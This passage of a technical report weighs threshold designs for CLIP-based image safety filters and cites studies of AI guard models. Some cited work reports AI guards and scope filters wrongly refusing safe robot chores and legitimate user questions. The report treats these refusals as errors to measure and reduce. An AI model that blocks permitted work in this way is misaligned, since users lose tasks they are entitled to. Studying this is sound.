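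The same trade-off holds in general. Suppose each rule has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, blocking only items that both rules flag would give a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 0.25%, while blocking items that either rule flags would give 99% and 9.75%. Their errors won't be independent, because both rules use the same harm score. Whatever the correlation, blocking only items that both rules flag can't catch more harmful items than either rule alone, and blocking items that either rule flags can't block fewer harmless ones.

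Requiring both rules protects beginners, since a clumsy drawing with an ordinary harm score stays below τ, but it keeps the relative threshold's loophole. This combination makes sense where wrong blocks have serious consequences and harmful uploads rarely fit the task. Accepting either rule is mainly useful for choosing items for human review.

Some filters apply both an absolute and a relative threshold, but one of the two never affects the result. The version of SafeCLIP that Kim and colleagues tested seems to be an example. If its scores come from a single softmax, they sum to 1, so a harmful score above 0.6 leaves less than 0.4 for the neutral category, and comparing the two never changes the verdict.

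The results with that filter also varied widely with the rules it enforced. Recall was 82.9% for violations of a food safety code but 41.8% for violations of a social network's content standards. The larger model, given the rules but no filter, had recall of only 34.5% and 16.5%, respectively. On advertising rules, the filter raised recall from 57.5% to 71.9%, but F1 fell slightly, which implies that the share of flags that were correct dropped from about 57% to 45%.

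### Comparing with "a drawing"

A neutral reference can do better on the four drawings than either combination. Suppose the developer also measures each picture's similarity to the text "a drawing", called s_n, and blocks a picture if s_h > s_n + 0.03:

| Drawing | Harm score (s_h) | Similarity to "a drawing" (s_n) | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skilled, harmless | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 | Allow |
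| B: clumsy, harmless | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 | Allow |
| C: on task, harmful | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | Block |
| D: harmless, different medium | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.02 | Allow |

All four verdicts are right, and any margin from −0.02 up to just below 0.07 would give the same result. The rule also catches the copy of C that the absolute threshold missed. That copy is in a medium that lowers every score by 0.06, so its harm score falls to 0.23 and its neutral score to 0.16, but the difference is still 0.07.

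These numbers are made up, and they assume that the medium moves s_n and s_h by the same amount and that skill doesn't move s_n at all, so the good result follows from the assumptions. If B were so rough that its similarity to "a drawing" was only 0.16, its difference would be 0.04 and the filter would block it. Crude work might also look *more* like "a drawing" than polished work does, and then the rule would be lenient towards beginners and harsh on experts. A developer has to test real pictures to find out how skill affects the scores.

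A good reference rises and falls with the medium, the image quality and anything else that changes the harm score without making a picture more harmful, but not with the user's skill. The task score varies with all of these, including skill. The variance condition for the task score also applies to the neutral score, with s_n in place of s_t, so the developer can check from harmless uploads alone whether subtracting the neutral score reduces the spread.

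A related problem provides good evidence for the first requirement. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning*, tested CLIP on 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of people. When CLIP chose between "dog" and "person" for each photograph, it was right 99.5% of the time. But when they compared the photographs by their similarity to "person" alone, a significant portion of the dogs scored higher than the people did. Some pictures get higher scores than others with every text. An absolute threshold on "person" would therefore have made many mistakes on photographs that CLIP could classify almost perfectly by choosing between the two words.

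Their remedy was to compare each picture's score with its scores for 180 everyday categories, such as those in the COCO and CIFAR image collections. They tested this by having CLIP find the part of a photograph that a phrase describes. The neutral comparison raised accuracy from 50.5% to 60.9% on one validation set, but lowered it slightly on another, from 68.1% to 67.7%.

The reference can be an average of many embeddings instead of a single phrase. In *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023) used the average embedding of a batch of test items as the reference, and report a clear advantage over plain similarity on a wide variety of tasks. A safety filter could similarly compare each upload with the average embedding of several hundred ordinary descriptions, which would reduce the influence of any one description's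 wording.

The closest published safety filter is the original SafeCLIP, which describes each of its categories, including the neutral one, with five texts. According to *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 had a defence success rate of 66.9% on toxic images with SafeCLIP, compared with at most 3.2% in any category without it. The rate with SafeCLIP ranged from 55.5% for alcohol to 87.2% for pornography, and the false positive rate on neutral images was 3.2%. These results depend on the chatbot's response to a warning as well as on the filter, so they don't isolate the neutral category's effect. They also don't measure how SafeCLIP would treat clumsy drawings.

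### Fitting the weights to data

With enough labels, a developer can let the data determine how much of the task score to subtract. The proposed knife experiment used a rule of this kind:

p = σ(a·s_h − b·s_t + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This rule includes the absolute threshold (b = 0), the relative threshold (a = b) and CLIP's standard classifier as special cases. Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP's classifier amounts to a logistic regression with no constant term and a single temperature, T. For two labels, a = b = 1/T and c = 0. Fitting the rule lets a, b and c all vary.

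If the filter blocks everything with p above a cutoff k, and w = b/a, the rule becomes:

block if s_h > w·s_t + (ln(k/(1 − k)) − c)/a

On the graph of harm score against task score, this is a straight line with slope w. The slope can be anywhere between 0, which gives the horizontal line of the absolute threshold, and 1, which gives the 45-degree line of the relative threshold.

A little algebra shows what w should be. Among harmless items, the variance of s_h − w·s_t is σ_h² + w²σ_t² − 2wρσ_hσ_t. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives:

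w = ρσ_h/σ_t

This is the best weight if harmful pictures fit the task as well as harmless ones do. If harmful pictures tend to be off task, a low task score is itself evidence of harm, and the best weight is larger. The table applies this to the two invented cases from the discussion of variance, with the same assumptions and every threshold set to catch 95% of harmful pictures:

| Case | Best w | False positives, best w | Harm score alone | Full subtraction |
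|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill varies, harmful pictures on task | 0.2 | 3% | 9% | 61% |
| Skill varies, harmful pictures off task | 0.3 | 0.4% | 9% | 13% |
| Similar skill, varied media, harmful pictures on task | 0.8 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.1% |

Partial subtraction beats both standard designs in all three rows. With the best weight, it can't do worse than either, because both are special cases of it. The advantage would be smaller on new data, since the developer would have to estimate the weight from a limited sample.

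The fitted rule can still be unfair to beginners. Drawing B's task score is 0.12 lower than A's. With w = 0.2, this raises its fitted score by 0.024, compared with 0.12 under full subtraction, so the penalty for clumsiness shrinks but doesn't vanish. There is a worse possibility. If the novices in the labelled sample happen to break the rules more often, the fit will treat a poor match to the task as a sign of harm and apply this to every novice, including those who have never done anything wrong. A developer can prevent this by fixing b at zero, or by using the neutral score instead:

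p = σ(a·s_h − d·s_n + c)

On the invented drawings, the neutral score also leaves more room for error. With w = 0.3, a rule using the task score classifies all four drawings and the copy of C correctly only if the cutoff on s_h − 0.3·s_t lies between 0.149 and 0.152, a gap of 0.003. With the neutral score, the gap is 0.09.

The constant c needs attention as well. A sample for fitting usually contains far more harmful items than the service does. If the harmful share is π′ in the sample and π in real use, the developer should add this to c:

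ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π′/(1 − π′))

If half the sample is harmful but only 1% of a service's uploads are, the correction to the log-odds is −4.6. Without it, the classifier would assign a 50% probability of harm to an item whose true probability is 1%.

Some evidence suggests that the best mixture depends on the data. Wang and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the raw and balanced scores, giving the balanced score three-quarters of the weight. On the validation set where balancing alone had slightly hurt performance, the mixture reached 69.7%, better than either score alone. On the other set it reached 57.6%, below the 60.9% from balancing alone. They had chosen the weight using the first set, so the mixture would be expected to do better there.

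### Deciding harm and task fit separately

All the rules so far turn the scores into one verdict. A service that needs to check both safety and relevance can make two decisions instead. The harm decision uses s_h, with an absolute threshold or a neutral reference, and can block content. The fit decision uses s_t and can only lower a picture's rank or prompt the user to try again, so poor fit never counts as a safety violation.

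Drawing B would then appear near the bottom of the leaderboard, which is appropriate for a clumsy drawing. Drawing C would be blocked however well it matched the prompt. The version of Paint.wtf that Roboflow described on 28 March 2021 was close to this design because its penalty for written letters affected only the ranking.

Keeping the decisions separate also makes the service's messages and records more accurate. "We couldn't tell that this was a raccoon" gives a player something to improve, whereas a notice about indecent content is confusing and possibly upsetting. And if the service suspends people after three violations, bad drawings won't count toward the total.

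*Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a chatbot for questions about a university's policies, applies this idea to text. Its developers found that strict scope rules often left users stuck, because a legitimate question could contain a term that triggered a refusal. Their system extracts the relevant keywords, searches the policy documents for related material and, if it finds any, suggests other ways to phrase the question. The safety rules stay as strict as before. The developers left user studies for later, so it is not yet known whether the suggestions help.

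### Giving the context to a guard model

Another way to use context is to show it to a guard model, instead of subtracting a score for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested guards for AI systems that control a household robot in a simulator. The tests included 300 safe chores, so every block on these was a mistake. The guards in the table checked the robot's plan before it acted, either from the text alone or with an image from the robot's camera:

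| Guard | Planning model | False positives: text only | With image | Chores completed: text only | With image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | GPT-4o | 21.7% | 11.7% | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard | GPT-4o | 31.1% | 19.4% | 45.8% | 50.5% |
| EMBGuard | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.8% | 18.1% | 45.2% | 50.7% |

Giving the guards the image cut false positives by roughly a third to a half and raised the share of chores the robot finished by about 5 percentage points. The robot still finished fewer chores with these guards than with no guard, when it finished 64.8% with GPT-4o and 61.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

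Changing the text the guard checked made more difference than adding an image. When Llama Guard checked the original instruction instead of the plan, it wrongly blocked only 2.7% of the safe chores from the text alone and 1.7% with the image. The researchers suggest that a detailed plan contains action verbs that seem riskier out of context.

Fewer wrong blocks don't necessarily mean that the guard is better at telling harmful plans from harmless ones. The researchers think that the image, which mostly shows ordinary household objects, dilutes the signs of danger in the text, so the guard blocks fewer harmless plans but also misses more harmful ones. A developer who gives a guard more context should therefore measure recall again before keeping the change, and may need to lower the threshold.

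### Four services

In a children's drawing game, the service assigns the task, skill varies enormously, and a child can add something rude to a drawing for any prompt. Fingers, mice and styluses also produce different kinds of lines. These conditions favor measuring harm against a neutral reference and using the task score separately and gently, if the game ranks drawings at all. A missed detection could expose other children to an obscene picture, while a false alarm could give a six-year-old a warning about a badly drawn pig. The game can make wrong blocks less harmful by keeping flagged drawings out of the public gallery until an adult has looked at them, without telling the child that anything is wrong.

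A low threshold is then practical. At the lower threshold's error rates in the earlier example, a game that receives 10,000 drawings a day would flag 590 of them. Checking those 590 at ten seconds each would take under 100 minutes.

An image generator is different because users write the task. Its filter shouldn't use the prompt as a reference, for the reason given under the first question. Users' drawing skill matters little because the model does the drawing. Media range from photographs to pixel art, so the filter needs either a neutral reference or a separate absolute threshold for each style. If the service uses a neutral reference, it should choose the text from a fixed list of phrases, such as "a photo" or "a painting", and not copy it from the user's prompt.

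Absolute thresholds without such an adjustment can produce baffling results. Stable Diffusion blocked an image when Boykis tried to generate dolphins. The advice in the documentation Boykis quotes is to tweak the prompt or use a different random seed. A wrong block like this only means trying again, but a user who doesn't know what triggered it may have to try several times.

It also makes sense to judge the picture more than the prompt. *Safe responses matter* (2026) studied guards for chatbots that accept images, and attributes their unnecessary refusals to judging the input without considering the output. Its own guard, OutGuard, uses the model's internal representations to evaluate the answer as the model produces it. This significantly reduced unnecessary refusals without making the guard worse at detecting attacks. The study was not about image generators, but the argument carries over,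 because a prompt can seem more or less harmful than the picture it produces.

The developer of a single-subject assistant defines its task and can reasonably filter out off-topic requests. Using the topic filter as the safety filter too is risky, because harmful requests can be on topic. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects harmful requests specific to finance, medicine or law. One asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. A banking assistant's topic filter would let this request through because it is about finance.

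General moderation tools didn't recognise such requests either. OpenAI's moderation service scored an F1 of 0.5% on the test prompts, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard and 93.3% for a guard that Choi and colleagues trained on examples from these fields. People with banking experience checked the finance labels, but not the medical or legal ones. A specialised assistant therefore needs a harm check suited to its subject, with an absolute threshold on the probability of harm.

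The topic filter has its own two error rates, the share of relevant questions it refuses and the share of irrelevant ones it accepts. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured both in language models instructed to act as one of 21 specialised assistants. The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99.1% of relevant questions and refused 99.3% of plainly irrelevant ones, but it refused only 28.7% of irrelevant questions reworded to look relevant. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76.4% of the disguised questions, but also more than a quarter of the relevant ones. The benchmark's combined score put Mistral slightly ahead, 80.0 to 77.8. A service whose customers rarely disguise their questions would probably still prefer Qwen, so it should compare the separate rates rather than rely on the combined score.

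When a question seems off topic, the assistant can offer to rephrase it, as the university chatbot does. The railway assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* could show different messages for vague questions and failed searches, so that an engineer knows whether to reword the question or report a fault.

An open platform has no assigned task, so an upload can be compared only with its caption, which the uploader controls. Chua and colleagues similarly note that "off-topic" means little when a chatbot is instructed to chat about anything. Uploads come in every medium, so a neutral reference matched to the type of content is worth testing against absolute thresholds for each category of harm.

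A large platform's communities may also have different rules. Ding and colleagues mention that X allows consensual adult content if users label it, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. The platform can handle this with one score and several thresholds, as FlexGuard does. It also has a steady supply of real uploads to label, so it is the most likely of the four to benefit from a fitted rule.

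### Checks before and after launch

The four drawings can serve as a template for a set of tests. The developer starts with a few hundred real drawings and makes altered copies with known answers:

- the same harmless picture in another medium, which the filter should still allow;
- a rougher copy of a harmless picture, which it should also allow;
- a skilled, on-task picture with a harmful object added, which it should block;
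- a harmful picture with the words of the prompt written on it, which it should still block.

If the filter allows all 200 rougher copies in a test, the true rate of wrong blocks on such copies is probably below 1.5%. These tests are easy to repeat, but altered copies are not real uploads, so the service still needs the audit by skill band.

The next step is to run the candidate rules on live uploads without letting them block anything. To compare two rules, the developer only needs to label items where their verdicts differ, because the rest affect both equally. Suppose that, out of 10,000 uploads, only the absolute threshold would block 300, of which 10 are harmful, and only the neutral reference would block another 40, of which 30 are harmful. Labeling these 340 items shows that switching from the absolute threshold to the neutral reference would catch 20 more harmful items and block 280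 fewer harmless ones. These labels don't measure either rule's recall, since both rules may miss some of the same harmful items.

Labelling speed affects how much checking a service can do. Ding and colleagues had people correct labels proposed by a language model, which raised their speed from about 25 to 90 items an hour. The 3,500 or so labels needed to check calibration in three skill bands would take about 140 hours at the slower speed and 39 at the faster. The annotators' judgement might drift towards the model's suggestions, so it would be wise to have them label a random part of the sample without suggestions.

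Before launch, the service should also write down what would make it change or withdraw the filter, such as a false positive rate above 3% in any skill band. Such a limit is harder to set fairly once the results are in. A pilot with a small share of users then shows how people respond to being blocked, which the silent trial can't show.

After launch, the service should keep labelling random samples of both allowed and blocked content. Chua and colleagues recommend sampling real queries and retraining on them, since the artificial examples that trained their filter may differ from what people ask. Tracking the share of uploads blocked for each skill band, medium and prompt would also help, because a problem with one new brush might not show in the overall figure.

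Using a neutral reference also requires monitoring the average harm and neutral scores of ordinary uploads. If the average harm score rises and the average neutral score doesn't, the reference is no longer tracking the medium, and the margin will be too small. Changing the CLIP version or the wording of either text requires setting a new margin and running the altered copies again.

For the separate fit decision, the most useful figure is how many people succeed on their second try. If most beginners who are asked to redraw their picture give up, the request is effectively a block, and the service should count it as one in the audit.
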